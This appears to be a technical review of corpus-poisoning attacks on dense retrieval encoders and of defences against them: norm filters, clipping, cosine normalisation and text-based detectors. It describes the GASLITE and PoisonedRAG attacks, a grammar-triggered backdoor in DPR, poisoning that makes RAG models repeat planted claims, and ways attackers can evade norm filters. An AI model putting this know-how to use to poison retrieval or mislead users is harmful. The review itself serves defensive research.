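Layer normalisation can't by itself explain why Contriever differs from ANCE, because Contriever uses it too. Contriever is built on BERT, which ends every layer with this operation (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024, *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*). This limits the length of the vector that BERT produces for each token. The two encoders differ in how they turn these token vectors into one embedding, a step called pooling. ANCE starts from the vector of a special token at the beginning of the text, while Contriever averages the vectors of all the tokens.

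An average can be much shorter than the vectors that go into it. If t₁, …, tₙ are the token vectors and m is their average, then

‖m‖² = average of ‖tᵢ‖² − average of ‖tᵢ − m‖²

The last term is the variance, which measures how far the token vectors are from their average. The formula follows from expanding ‖tᵢ − m‖² into ‖tᵢ‖² − 2 tᵢ · m + ‖m‖² and averaging over the tokens. The middle term becomes −2‖m‖², which leaves the average of ‖tᵢ‖² minus ‖m‖².

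If layer normalisation keeps all the token vectors at about the same length, the length of their average depends almost entirely on how well they agree in direction. Here are three pairs of vectors that all have length 5:

| Token vectors | Average squared length | Variance | Length of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) and (4, 3) | 25 | 0.5 | 4.95 |
| (3, 4) and (−4, 3) | 25 | 12.5 | 3.54 |
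| (3, 4) and (−3, −4) | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found this trade-off in real models. They collected the vectors that BERT's sixth layer produced for the same token in many different sentences. The average squared length was 494 for "once" and 486 for "winked", so the individual vectors were about 22 long in both cases. But the average vector for "once" was only 15.5 long, compared with 20.1 for "winked", whose vectors varied less from sentence to sentence.

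They averaged one token's vectors across many sentences, whereas Contriever averages the vectors of different tokens within one passage. They also found that token vectors vary least in length in the middle layers, while Contriever uses the last layer. The formula holds for any set of vectors, but the assumption that their lengths are nearly equal is less reliable in the last layer.

The formula and the ArguAna norms show how much Contriever might let the norm grow. An average can't be longer than the root mean square length of its token vectors, so the tokens in a typical adversarial passage must have a root mean square length of at least about 8.51. If the tokens in ordinary passages are similarly long, the squared norm of an ordinary passage with a norm of 1.69 is at most (1.69 / 8.51)² ≈ 4% of its tokens' average squared length. The other 96% or more is variance, which averaging removes.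 An attacker can lengthen the embedding by choosing tokens whose vectors are more similar, without making any single token vector longer.

On this account, both types of encoder have a maximum embedding norm, and ordinary passages are already close to it when the embedding is a single layer-normalised vector. If the encoder averages token vectors instead, ordinary passages can be far below the maximum, because most of the token vectors' length cancels out.

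Passage length is unlikely to explain the growth on Contriever. The adversarial passages have only 50 tokens, while ArguAna's ordinary texts average 167 words, and token vectors cancel less when fewer are averaged. But even if the tokens pointed in unrelated directions, cutting a passage from 200 tokens to 50 would only double the norm of its average, and the measured norm is five times as large.

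Averaging doesn't favour longer adversarial passages either, since adding more tokens that agree equally well leaves the average about the same. Zhong and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They attacked Contriever-ms with sets of 50 passages and varied the passage length. The success rate rose from 63.5% with 10 tokens to 81.6% with 20, then stayed at about 80% with 50 and 100. The attacker seems to need enough tokens to steer the embedding, after which more tokens add little.

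This explanation is still an inference. None of these studies tests it directly by reporting how closely Contriever's token vectors align in adversarial and ordinary passages.

### Whether pooling explains the other encoders

The same account could answer Ben-Tov and Sharif's question about mMPNet. Like ANCE, mMPNet uses the vector of the special first token. Its underlying language model, MPNet, ends each layer with layer normalisation, as BERT does, so the final embedding should have a limited length even without ANCE's extra step. Dragon+ also uses the first token's vector, and unequal gains could allow its small 8% growth. But nobody has checked the gains in these models, and other features of their training could also limit the norm.

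The main weakness of the evidence is that Contriever and Contriever-ms are the only dot-product encoders with averaged embeddings in these studies. They share an architecture and most of their training, so another shared feature, such as Contriever's original training without labelled data, could equally explain why their norms grow.

The cosine encoders E5 and MiniLM could help to test whether averaging token vectors lets the norm grow. Like Contriever, they average these vectors, and they then scale the result to length one. If averaging is the cause, adversarial passages optimised for the dot product should have unusually large norms on these encoders before the scaling. If their norms barely grow, the cause is more likely to be something specific to Contriever.

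Newer encoders may behave differently, because many are built on large language models, which usually normalise before each block of a layer instead of after it. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that the lengths of token vectors varied more in GPT-2, which has this design, than in BERT. But such models usually normalise once more before their final output, which would again limit the length of a single token's vector. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked three newer encoders, Qwen3-Embedding, GTE-ModernBERT and Stella, and got a passage into the top ten for every known query they targeted. They report success rates but no norms, so it isn't known how far an attacker could lengthen these encoders' embeddings if a system used them with an unscaled dot product.

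### Norm growth and attack success

Attacks succeed more often on encoders where the norm grows more, but the evidence comes from few encoders. Ben-Tov and Sharif found this pattern in four dot-product encoders, two of which are Contriever models, and they leave what causes it to later work. Li and colleagues compare norms for only two of their seven encoders. They call the link between norm and robustness intuitive and also leave it for further study.

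One of Ben-Tov and Sharif's results suggests that length itself helps adversarial passages. On Contriever-ms, GASLITE's passages did better than the simulated ideal vector, whose norm was at the 99th percentile of ordinary passages. They attribute this to norms outside the ordinary range. Extra length is the natural explanation, since no text can be better aligned with the centroid than the ideal vector. Direction could also explain the result, because the average score is only a proxy for the number of queries won, and a passage whose vector points away from the centroid could sometimes win more of them.

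Other results suggest that Contriever has weaknesses besides length. It was the only encoder on which pasting sample queries into a single passage had any success against unseen queries about the same concept. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that this is because Contriever, unlike the others, was not trained on MS MARCO. That can't explain why Contriever-ms, which was trained on MS MARCO, is almost as vulnerable to GASLITE.

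Contriever was also unusually easy to fool with an attack that had a different objective. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025) tried to produce nonsensical documents whose embeddings closely matched those of genuine documents. A vector much longer than its target would be a poor match, so this objective doesn't reward extra length. The attack still had a very high success rate against a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, at every setting they tried. They didn't report the norms of the finished documents, so some may have been long by accident, but the result makes it less likely that length fully explains Contriever's weakness.

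Limited norm growth doesn't make an encoder safe. Li and colleagues' attack without known queries had little effect on Dragon+, which they attribute partly to the small increase in norm. But the attack worked when they gave the attacker sample queries from Natural Questions.

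## Filtering passages by the largest benign norm

On the two Contriever models, adversarial passages have embeddings with much larger norms than ordinary text. A defender can therefore set a limit on the norm and reject every passage above it. Zhong and colleagues noted in 2023 that unusual norms could expose adversarial passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the simplest version of this filter, which sets the limit at the largest norm of any benign passage.

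### How the filter works

The defender needs a corpus they trust and the encoder that the search system uses. They then:

1. Embed every passage in the trusted corpus.
2. Compute the norm of each embedding and record the largest, T.
3. Embed each new passage when it arrives and compute its norm.
4. Reject the passage if its norm is above T, and otherwise add it to the index.

For example, if the trusted norms are 1.4, 1.7 and 1.9, T is 1.9. The filter then accepts a new passage with a norm of 1.8 and rejects one with a norm of 2.8.

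Checking the norm adds almost no computation to a search system, which has to embed every passage anyway. For an embedding of 768 numbers, the check takes 768 multiplications, about as many additions and one comparison, since the defender can compare squared norms and skip the square root. Running the encoder on a typical passage takes billions of operations. The check also needs no sample of user queries, no second model to judge the text and no examples of attacks. It runs once per passage and adds no delay when someone searches.

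T must be set separately for each encoder and each way of preparing the text. A limit of 2 is reasonable for Contriever but would reject practically everything on Dragon+, where ordinary passages have norms around 66. Many systems also split documents into chunks before embedding them, so the defender has to check each chunk rather than the whole document. Splitting can put adversarial and ordinary text in the same chunk, as often happened in Ben-Tov and Sharif's Harry Potter test. If the encoder averages token vectors, a mixed chunk would probably have a smaller norm than the adversarial text alone.

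### What "zero false positives" covers

The filter rejects nothing in the corpus used to set T, so its false-positive rate on that corpus is zero. Passages added later may be wrongly rejected, but if they resemble the old ones, the false-positive rate is small and easy to calculate.

Suppose the defender sets T from n benign passages, and then one more benign passage arrives. If it is statistically no different from the others, each of the n + 1 passages is equally likely to be the longest. The new passage exceeds T only if it is the longest, so

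P(false rejection) ≤ 1 / (n + 1)

The probability can be lower if two passages tie, because the filter accepts a passage whose norm equals T. The argument holds for any distribution of norms.

If m new benign passages arrive, the filter wrongly rejects at most m / (n + 1) of them on average. The probability that it rejects any is at most m / (n + m), because this happens only if the passage with the largest norm among all n + m is a new one.

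| Passages used to set T | New benign passages | Expected false rejections | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 million | about 8,800 | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 8.8 million | 88 | 99% |
| 8.8 million | 88,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 8.8 million | 8.8 million | 1 | 50% |

These figures are averages over all the calibration samples the defender might have drawn, and an unlucky sample may contain no passages with large norms. The filter's true error rate exceeds p only if all n calibration passages fall outside the share p of benign passages with the largest norms, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 calibration passages, there is a 37% chance that the filter will reject more than one in 1,000 benign passages. To be 95% sure of rejecting fewer than one in 10,000, the defender needs about 30,000 calibration passages.

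The largest norm in a calibration corpus tends to increase with the size of the corpus, so a larger corpus sets a higher limit. This reduces false rejections but leaves the attacker more room below the limit. If norms followed a bell curve, the largest of 1,000 would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 8.8 million about 5.3.

### How calibration fails

The 1/(n + 1) bound assumes that new passages resemble the old ones. A growing corpus can easily break that assumption, for example when a search engine for encyclopedia articles starts to index forum posts or tables.

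Norms can differ considerably between kinds of ordinary text. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the average squared norm of five sets of medical questions embedded with Contriever. The average was between 3.5 and 4.6 for four sets, a norm of roughly 1.9 to 2.1, and 11.6 for the fifth, a norm of about 3.4. The scores and angles in the same results suggest that the textbook passages these questions retrieved had norms of only about 1.6. If a defender set T from textbooks and then added an archive of exam questions, the filter could reject many of the questions even though nobody had optimised them.

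The figure for the fifth set needs checking, because the paper gives an average of only 2.95 for a sample that seems to come from the same exam. But the other four sets have norms around 2, which is among the largest for ordinary passages on Contriever-ms.

A single unusual passage can also set T too high. Suppose every passage in a corpus has a norm of at most 2.0, except one that repeats the same phrase and has a norm of 3.0. T is then 3.0, and the filter lets through any passage with a norm between 2.0 and 3.0. That could include an adversarial passage like the one about Hopalong Cassidy's horse, whose norm was at least 2.79.

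Poison in the calibration corpus has the same effect. One adversarial passage with a norm of 8.51, the average that Li and colleagues measured on Contriever, would raise T to at least 8.51 and let in most of what the filter should stop. A defender who calibrates the filter on the corpus they want to clean will remove nothing, because T will equal the largest norm in that corpus. The owner of a system that has been indexing public web pages for years may have no corpus that is certain to be clean.

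To guard against both outliers and poison, the defender can ignore the r passages with the largest norms and set the limit at the next largest norm. If at most r of the calibration passages are outliers or poison, the limit can't exceed the largest norm among the rest. The filter then rejects r calibration passages and, in expectation, at most (r + 1)/(n + 1) of new benign passages. With r = 100 and n = 8.8 million, that bound is about one in 87,000, and a person could read the 100 rejected passages in an afternoon.

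### The test against GASLITE

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the filter on Contriever-ms under conditions that avoid these calibration problems. They took T from benign MS MARCO passages, then added ten GASLITE passages for each of their eight concepts. Without the filter, at least one of a concept's ten passages ranked in the top ten results for 99.9% of unseen queries about that concept. The GASLITE passages had norms above T, so the filter removed them without rejecting any benign passage.

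This is strong evidence that the filter stops an attack that ignores norms on an encoder where norms grow freely, but it doesn't show how well the filter would work on other encoders. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose Contriever-ms for its search quality, but mMPNet's search quality score was almost the same, 40.73 against 40.72 out of 100. mMPNet would have been a harder test, since it is the encoder they single out for limiting norms. The result also applies only to attackers who don't know about the filter, because those who do can penalise norm during optimisation.

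### Lower limits

A limit below the largest benign norm leaves the attacker a smaller range of norms but rejects some benign passages. At the 99th percentile, the filter would reject 1% of MS MARCO, or about 88,000 of its 8.8 million passages. If ten adversarial passages were also above the limit, only about one in 8,800 rejected passages would be adversarial, and finding them by hand would be impractical. At the 99.99th percentile, the filter would reject about 880 benign passages, few enough to review by hand.

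The harm to search could be greater than you would expect from the 1%. If an encoder gives relevant passages longer embeddings, as Feng and Watanabe's did, a low norm limit removes useful passages more often than useless ones.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, tested how a low norm limit affects retrieval. They set the limit at 1.7 for a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, well below the norm of about 2 that ordinary passages can reach. Even without an attack, ranking quality fell on all three datasets, as measured by nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. The largest drop was on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

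| Dataset | No filter | Limit of 1.7 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.488 | 0.425 | 13% |
| HotpotQA | 0.604 | 0.383 | 37% |
| MS MARCO | 0.515 | 0.432 | 16% |

When Kim and colleagues added five poisoned documents for each of 200 queries on Natural Questions, ranking quality dropped to 0.196 without the filter. With the filter, it was 0.424, almost the same as without an attack, because the filter removed every poisoned document from the results. A limit at the largest benign norm would have reduced search quality less, but it might have let some poisoned documents through.

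### Poison with ordinary norms

The filter has no effect on a passage that ranks high because of its direction alone. The simplest way to make one is to copy the expected query into it. On Contriever-ms, Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages with a pasted query reached the top ten for 59% of known queries. For a query like the one about the horse, a passage needs a norm of only about 1.1 to match these passages' average score. Ben-Tov and Sharif don't report the passages' norms, but the attack doesn't require unusual ones.

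Xian and colleagues studied this kind of attack on medical search. They appended a false or private statement to a question and added the result to the corpus, without optimising any words. Across 225 combinations of corpus, encoder, question set and statement, the poisoned document ranked in the top two for 58% to 100% of questions. The success of a norm check depended on the encoder, although they call such checks ineffective in their introduction, citing another paper. The check caught more than 95% of the poisoned documents on Contriever, but fewer than half in every case on MedCPT and Specter, two encoders for biomedical and scientific text.

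Xian and colleagues suggest that the check works on Contriever because it gives longer documents longer embeddings, and the poisoned documents differ in length from the clean ones. This explanation doesn't fit their data very well. Clean passages averaged between 119 and 296 tokens, depending on the corpus. Four of the five question sets averaged 63 tokens or fewer, and the sample statements add only 20 to 30 words. Most poisoned documents were therefore shorter than the clean ones. If length determined the norm as they suggest, the poisoned documents would have had smaller norms, and an upper limit would have missed them.

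A likelier explanation is that the questions have long embeddings on Contriever, with norms of about 1.9 or more, compared with about 1.6 for the textbook passages. Xian and colleagues found that appending unrelated text moves an embedding roughly at right angles to the original. Such a move lengthens the embedding, so a poisoned document's embedding should be at least as long as the question's. By the same reasoning, there should be a gap on MedCPT too, but the check failed there. This may be because MedCPT uses separate networks for queries and documents, so a question's norm may be a poor guide to the norm of a document that contains it.

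Xian and colleagues don't give the threshold they used for Contriever, so that result also doesn't test a limit set at the largest benign norm. Norms of around 2 are high for textbook passages but could still be below the maximum in a corpus of millions of passages.

Even optimised passages can have ordinary norms if the encoder allows little growth in the norm. Kim and colleagues set a norm limit of 13 for DPR and ran three attacks on three datasets. In eight of the nine tests, the filter removed no more than 2% of the poisoned documents in the retrieval results. The ninth figure, 13%, repeats the digits of the neighbouring entry in the paper's results and may be a misprint.

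In four of these tests, the filter increased the number of poisoned documents in the results. It removed benign documents with norms above 13, and the search replaced them with the next documents in the ranking, some of which were poisoned. In one test on Natural Questions, the number of poisoned documents rose from 145 to about 149. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to DPR's separate encoders for queries and documents. A limited norm could also explain it, because DPR takes its embedding from a single layer-normalised token vector.

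An attacker who has tampered with the encoder poses a different problem. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. They introduced grammar mistakes into 20% of DPR's training pairs, so that the encoder learned to match ungrammatical queries with ungrammatical passages. They then added mistakes to 10,000 of the 21 million Wikipedia passages in the corpus. At least one of these passages appeared in the top ten results for 0.9% of Natural Questions queries without mistakes and 26% of those with mistakes. On SQuAD, another question set, the figure for queries with mistakes was 61%.

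Long and colleagues plotted the norms of the altered passages and found them hard to distinguish from those of clean ones. This is expected, because the passages are ordinary text with a few mistakes, and nobody optimised them for a high score. But the measurement is weak evidence. The paper gives no numbers, and its description suggests that the norms may have come from GPT-2, a general language model, rather than the backdoored encoder. If so, a filter in the search system might have measured different norms. Rephrasing the queries worked better as a defence. In a smaller test, it cut the attack's top-ten success from 8.7% to 0.2% by removing the mistakes that trigger the backdoor.

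Finally, many systems store only unit-length embeddings and rank them by cosine. Every stored norm is 1, so T is 1 and the filter rejects nothing. A defender could measure norms before scaling the embeddings, but an attacker has no reason to make embeddings long when length doesn't affect their ranking.

In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) attacked a store of this kind. They targeted one query at a time, placing ten documents close to it in a corpus of 100,000. The documents were fluent text that combined the query's terms with a planted claim, and they filled all ten places in the results. A language model answering from those results repeated the claim for 88% of the target queries.

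### Detectors that use direction or text

Xian and colleagues propose replacing the norm with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding is from a set of clean ones, relative to how much the clean ones vary in each direction:

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the clean embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary. Suppose the clean embeddings are centred on (5, 0), and their two coordinates vary independently, with variance 1 in the first and 0.04 in the second. Embeddings at (6, 0) and (4.8, 3.6) both have norm 6, so a norm filter treats them alike. Their distances are 1²/1 = 1 and 0.2²/1 + 3.6²/0.04 ≈ 324, so this detector easily separates them.

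In nearly all of Xian and colleagues' tests, including those on MedCPT and Specter, this method caught almost every poisoned document. It needs more preparation than a norm filter, because the defender has to collect clean documents related to the queries they want to protect. It also has a higher built-in error rate, because Xian and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the clean documents, so about 5% of similar benign documents would fail. Without the false positive rate for their norm check, it isn't clear how much of the method's advantage comes from accepting more false positives.

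Kim and colleagues' method, GMTP, uses the gradient of the similarity score to find the words in each retrieved document that contribute most to its match with the query. It then hides those words one at a time and uses BERT to predict each one from the surrounding text. Words that an attacker chose to raise the score rarely make sense in context, so BERT gives them very low probabilities. GMTP rejects a document if the average of the lowest of these probabilities is below a threshold.

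Kim and colleagues compared GMTP with their norm limits and with a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The PoisonedRAG and Phantom attacks optimise individual tokens, much as the 2023 attack does. AdvDecoding uses a language model to write more fluent passages. The table gives the net reduction in poisoned documents among the top ten results on Natural Questions.

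| Detector and encoder | PoisonedRAG | Phantom | AdvDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm limit, Contriever | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Norm limit, DPR | 2% | −3% | 0% |
| Perplexity, Contriever | 99.8% | 100% | 87% |
| Perplexity, DPR | 99.6% | 100% | 55% |
| GMTP, Contriever | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| GMTP, DPR | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GMTP's advantage is that it works on both encoders. On Contriever, the norm limit did just as well and ran faster. The norm limit also removed all of the fluent AdvDecoding documents on MS MARCO, while the perplexity filter removed only 2%. With no attack, GMTP lowered Contriever's ranking quality on MS MARCO from 0.515 to 0.386, a larger loss than the norm limit caused. Kim and colleagues also expect GMTP to work poorly against false information written naturally, without optimised words, which a norm filter would probably miss too.

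An attacker can adapt to text-based detectors as well. Ben-Tov and Sharif applied the same maximum rule to perplexity on E5, rejecting every passage less predictable than the least predictable benign one. The filter worked against standard GASLITE, but the attack kept most of its success when they rewarded fluency during optimisation or optimised only ten tokens instead of 100.

Another approach, *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compares documents with one another, because attackers often add several similar documents for the same question. It links each document to its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, keeps only the unusually strong links, and flags any group of three or more documents that are all linked to one another. On HotpotQA, removing the flagged documents cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 97% to 6%.

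Jin and colleagues' method ignores norms, so it can work on a store of unit-length embeddings. But one or two adversarial passages can't form a group of three by themselves, and on Contriever-ms a single GASLITE passage can reach nearly all queries about a concept. A norm filter checks each passage separately, so it can catch a single adversarial passage if the embedding is long enough. Jin and colleagues found that attackers could largely evade their method by using fewer or less similar documents, although this made the attacks less successful.

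Pathak and Sharma argue that no check on incoming documents can reliably stop a coordinated attack like theirs. They first tried a filter that rejects any document that would rank high for too many of a fixed set of test queries. Each of their documents served only one query, so it passed. The filter might still catch long embeddings in a dot-product system, since these tend to rank high for many queries. Pathak and Sharma then trained a classifier to distinguish their documents from legitimate uploads on a narrow subject. It caught only 4.2% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

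The paper also proves a limit for every filter that uses only the documents and a set of reference queries. This includes norm filters, which use only the document. At the same false-positive rate, a detector that also used the demand for each query caught all of the attacks, but a system can observe that demand only once people start searching.

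## Clipping or normalising embeddings, and what it costs

A norm filter deletes any passage whose embedding is too long, so a genuine passage with a long embedding can no longer be retrieved. The defender can instead keep the passage and change its stored embedding. Clipping shortens any embedding longer than a set limit to that limit. Normalising scales every embedding to length one, so that the system ranks by cosine similarity. Neither method changes an embedding's direction, so a passage that ranks high because of its direction will still get through.

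### Three treatments of a long embedding

In the earlier example, the query is at (4, 3), passage A is at (3, 4) with norm 5, and passage B is at (5, 12) with norm 13.

| Treatment | Score of A | Score of B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 56 | B |
| Filter at 6.5 | 24 | removed | A |
| Clip at 6.5 | 24 | 28 | B |
| Clip at 5 | 24 | 21.5 | A |
| Normalise passages | 4.8 | 4.3 | A |

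The filter removes B from the results of every query, including any that B answers well. Clipping at 6.5 halves B's score, but B still ranks above A because it remains longer. Once the two lengths are equal, A ranks higher because its direction is closer to the query's.

Clipping and normalising both take little compute, since the defender only multiplies each stored embedding by a number and doesn't rerun the encoder. Clipping, unlike normalising, needs a maximum norm, which the defender would normally choose from the norms of trusted passages. Poison or outliers among those passages can raise this maximum, just as they can raise a filter's threshold.

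For a clip level L, the formula is

clip(p) = p × min(‖p‖, L) / ‖p‖

If an embedding's norm is at most L, the fraction is 1 and the embedding stays the same. A longer embedding ends up with norm L. With L = 6.5, the fraction for B is 6.5/13 = 0.5, which moves B to (2.5, 6).

Zhong and colleagues proposed clipping in 2023, but their preprint prints the fraction upside down, as ‖p‖ / min(‖p‖, L). That formula would double B's norm to 26. It would also increase the norm of an adversarial embedding from 8.51, the average Li and colleagues measured on Contriever, to 41 at a clipping level of 1.75.

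The printed formula is almost certainly a misprint. The paper equates a clip level near zero with cosine similarity, which is right for the correct formula because every embedding then has the same length. At that level, the printed formula would rank passages by ‖p‖² cos θ, which rewards length more than the plain dot product does. The attack's success rate also fell steeply in the experiment, as expected if clipping shortened the long embeddings.

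### Clipping on Contriever

Zhong and colleagues tested clipping on Contriever with Natural Questions. Accuracy here is the share of questions with a relevant passage in the top 20 when there is no attack. The unclipped success rate is their figure for 50 adversarial passages.

| Clip level | Attack success rate | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
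| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Near zero (cosine) | 0.0% | 49.8% |

Contriever's norms on ArguAna help explain why clipping reduces attack success. Without clipping, a typical adversarial passage needs a cosine of only 0.16 with the question to tie with a typical genuine passage at 0.8. Clipping norms at 2.25 raises the required cosine to 0.60, and clipping at 1.75 raises it to 0.77. A passage aimed at many different questions can rarely get that close to any of them.

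Clipping embeddings to a maximum norm of 1.75 lowers accuracy by 3.3 points, or about 6%. Kim and colleagues' filter, with a similar limit of 1.7, lowered performance on Natural Questions by 13%. They used a different version of Contriever and a different measure, so the results are only roughly comparable, but clipping should do less harm because a clipped passage can still be retrieved.

Clipping at 2.25, the loosest level, lowers accuracy by 4.3 points, but tightening the clip to 1.75 recovers one of them. The test set has 3,452 questions, so that one point is about 35 questions and could be partly chance. The initial loss of about 148 questions is harder to attribute to chance. Clipping can lower a positive score but can't raise one, so a passage drops out of the top 20 only if clipping shortened its embedding. So for at least 148 questions, the relevant passages that dropped out had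 norms above 2.25, unless the unclipped figure comes from a different set-up. A filter at 2.25 would have deleted all of those passages.

A more serious limitation of the success rates is that Zhong and colleagues made their adversarial passages for the unclipped dot product and applied clipping afterwards. An attacker who expected clipping would maximise the clipped score instead. Once the norm passes L, that score stops rising with length, and the attacker can raise it only by turning the embedding towards the query centroid, which amounts to attacking cosine similarity. The 0.0% in the last row therefore applies only to passages optimised for the unclipped score.

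Gupta's strings of punctuation showed that Contriever is vulnerable to attacks that use direction alone, when each attack targets a single query. Ben-Tov and Sharif's ideal vectors suggest how vulnerable it might be to attacks on queries of every kind. These vectors have a norm at the 99th percentile of ordinary passages, so clipping at that level wouldn't change them. A set of 100 reached the top ten for 96% of unseen MS MARCO queries on Contriever and 62% on Contriever-ms. A real attacker would have to find text whose embeddings nearly match these vectors, and such text may not exist, but limiting the norm alone doesn't rule out a successful attack.

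### Attacks on encoders that use cosine

Ben-Tov and Sharif directly tested attacks optimised for cosine on five cosine encoders. The first column of results below shows the share of unseen queries about a concept for which one of ten GASLITE passages reached the top ten, averaged over eight concepts. The last column shows the success of 100 ideal vectors against queries of every kind.

| Encoder | Score | Ten passages, one concept | 100 ideal vectors, queries of every kind |
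|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 100% | 96% |
| Contriever-ms | Dot product | 99.9% | 62% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 79% | 81% |
| E5 | Cosine | 70% | 47% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 61% | 39% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 56% | 19% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 45% | 11% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 38% | 1% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 27% | 1% |

On the five cosine encoders, the adversarial passages reached the top ten for 27% to 79% of queries about a concept. On all nine encoders, they reached the top 100 for nearly every query. In systems that pass the first 100 results to a slower, more accurate ranking model, the passages would therefore usually reach that model.

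Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried a commercial scenario on E5. They invented a phone brand, generated 150 phone-shopping queries, and added 200 passages promoting real brands to MS MARCO. Ten copies of a plain advertisement for the invented brand never reached the top ten results, but ten versions with optimised text added did so for 76% of unseen queries. The corpus's roughly 115,000 passages mentioning the iPhone or related terms reached the top ten about as often.

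Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared the two scores on a single encoder, Contriever. They used passages from PoisonedRAG, an attack that writes each passage to assert a false answer to one question. Contriever retrieved five passages for each of 100 HotpotQA questions, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered from them. To make the comparison fair, they cut all passages to the same maximum length before embedding them.

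| | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing the false answer, one poisoned passage per question | 66 | 63 |
| The same, five poisoned passages per question | 95 | 97 |
| Of these, caught by the detector, one poisoned passage | 65 of 66 | 61 of 63 |
| Of these, caught by the detector, five poisoned passages | 0 of 95 | 0 of 97 |

Switching from dot product to cosine made almost no difference to the attack. The detector in the table looks for an unusual gap between the scores of the retrieved passages, and it failed against five poisoned passages with either measure. In Dahal and Xiong's main experiment, the five poisoned passages were the only ones retrieved, so the detector had no genuine scores to compare with theirs.

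The counts overstate how often the model endorsed the false answer, because they include answers that mention it only to reject it. In the main experiment, which used the dot product and five poisoned passages, 96 of 100 answers contained the false answer, but a second language model classified only 77 as endorsing it. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two scores much, since the same counting rule applies to both.

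### Dot-product encoders without Contriever

Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product encoders are more vulnerable than cosine encoders. Two of their four dot-product encoders are the closely related Contriever models. The averages below show how much the conclusion depends on those two models.

| GASLITE attack | All four dot-product encoders | ANCE and mMPNet only | Five cosine encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
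| One passage, one concept | 63% | 27% | 26% |
| Ten passages, one concept | 79% | 58% | 52% |
| 100 passages, queries of every kind | 42% | 9% | 7% |

Without the Contriever models, most of the difference disappears. In the ten-passage test, ANCE and mMPNet rank behind two of the five remaining cosine encoders and ahead of the other three. The remaining gap of about 7 points is smaller than the typical variation between concepts on the same encoder, which is 8 to 15 points. On Natural Questions, 100 passages aimed at queries of every kind reached 45% of the queries on E5 and 41% on ANCE, so E5, the cosine encoder, was slightly more vulnerable.

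Some evidence still supports the original conclusion. The three newer encoders that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested all use cosine. In tests on these encoders, ten passages reached between 20% and 53% of queries about a concept. Including them lowers the cosine average to 47% and widens the gap to 11 points.

mMPNet and aMPNet are the closest to a matched pair, because they build on the same language model. Ten adversarial passages reached 56% of queries on mMPNet, which uses the dot product, and 27% on aMPNet, which uses cosine. But aMPNet also averages its token vectors, while mMPNet uses only the first token's vector, so the similarity function isn't the only difference between them. Long embeddings probably don't explain the gap, because mMPNet limits norm growth.

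Anisotropy could explain part of it. On aMPNet, a toxic statement unrelated to the query has an average cosine of 0.00 with the query. On mMPNet, such a statement scores about a seventh as high as a GASLITE passage. If the two have similar norms and the GASLITE passage has a cosine near 0.95, as on aMPNet, the unrelated statement's cosine is about 0.14. Queries would then lie somewhat closer together on mMPNet, and one passage could cover more of them.

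A defender who replaces Contriever with a typical cosine encoder should therefore expect a large improvement, but much of it may come from dropping Contriever rather than from using cosine similarity. Switching from ANCE to Arctic would probably leave the defender worse off.

### What a passage's norm is worth to search

Normalising can make retrieval worse because it discards passage norms, which can carry useful information. Feng and Watanabe measured this effect by training copies of the same encoder with different similarity functions on about 82,000 MS MARCO examples, then testing each copy on several benchmarks. The benchmark scores below are for Contriever, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over three training runs.

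| Benchmark | Cosine | Dot product | Only passages normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO passages, TREC queries | 57.0 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| BEIR, 14 datasets on varied subjects | 41.0 | 43.5 | 42.5 |
| BRIGHT, queries that need reasoning | 7.4 | 12.5 | 9.8 |
| Questions that need several facts | 51.4 | 58.2 | 57.5 |

Cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, did no worse than the dot product on the kind of text the encoders saw in training. On unfamiliar material, it scored 2.5 points lower on BEIR and almost 7 points lower on questions that need several facts. Feng and Watanabe suggest that norms carry signs of relevance that apply across subjects, such as how specific a passage is.

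The gap on BEIR depends heavily on the scale, a fixed number by which the training loss multiplies every score before comparing passages. Feng and Watanabe used 20, which suited cosine best on the MS MARCO tests. When they raised it to 30, cosine scored 43.0 on BEIR, the same as the dot product at that setting, and lost only 0.4 points on the MS MARCO tests. On BRIGHT, cosine was still about 3 points behind. A defender who retrains an encoder for cosine and tunes the scale may therefore lose very little on ordinary searches, but somewhat more on searches that need reasoning.

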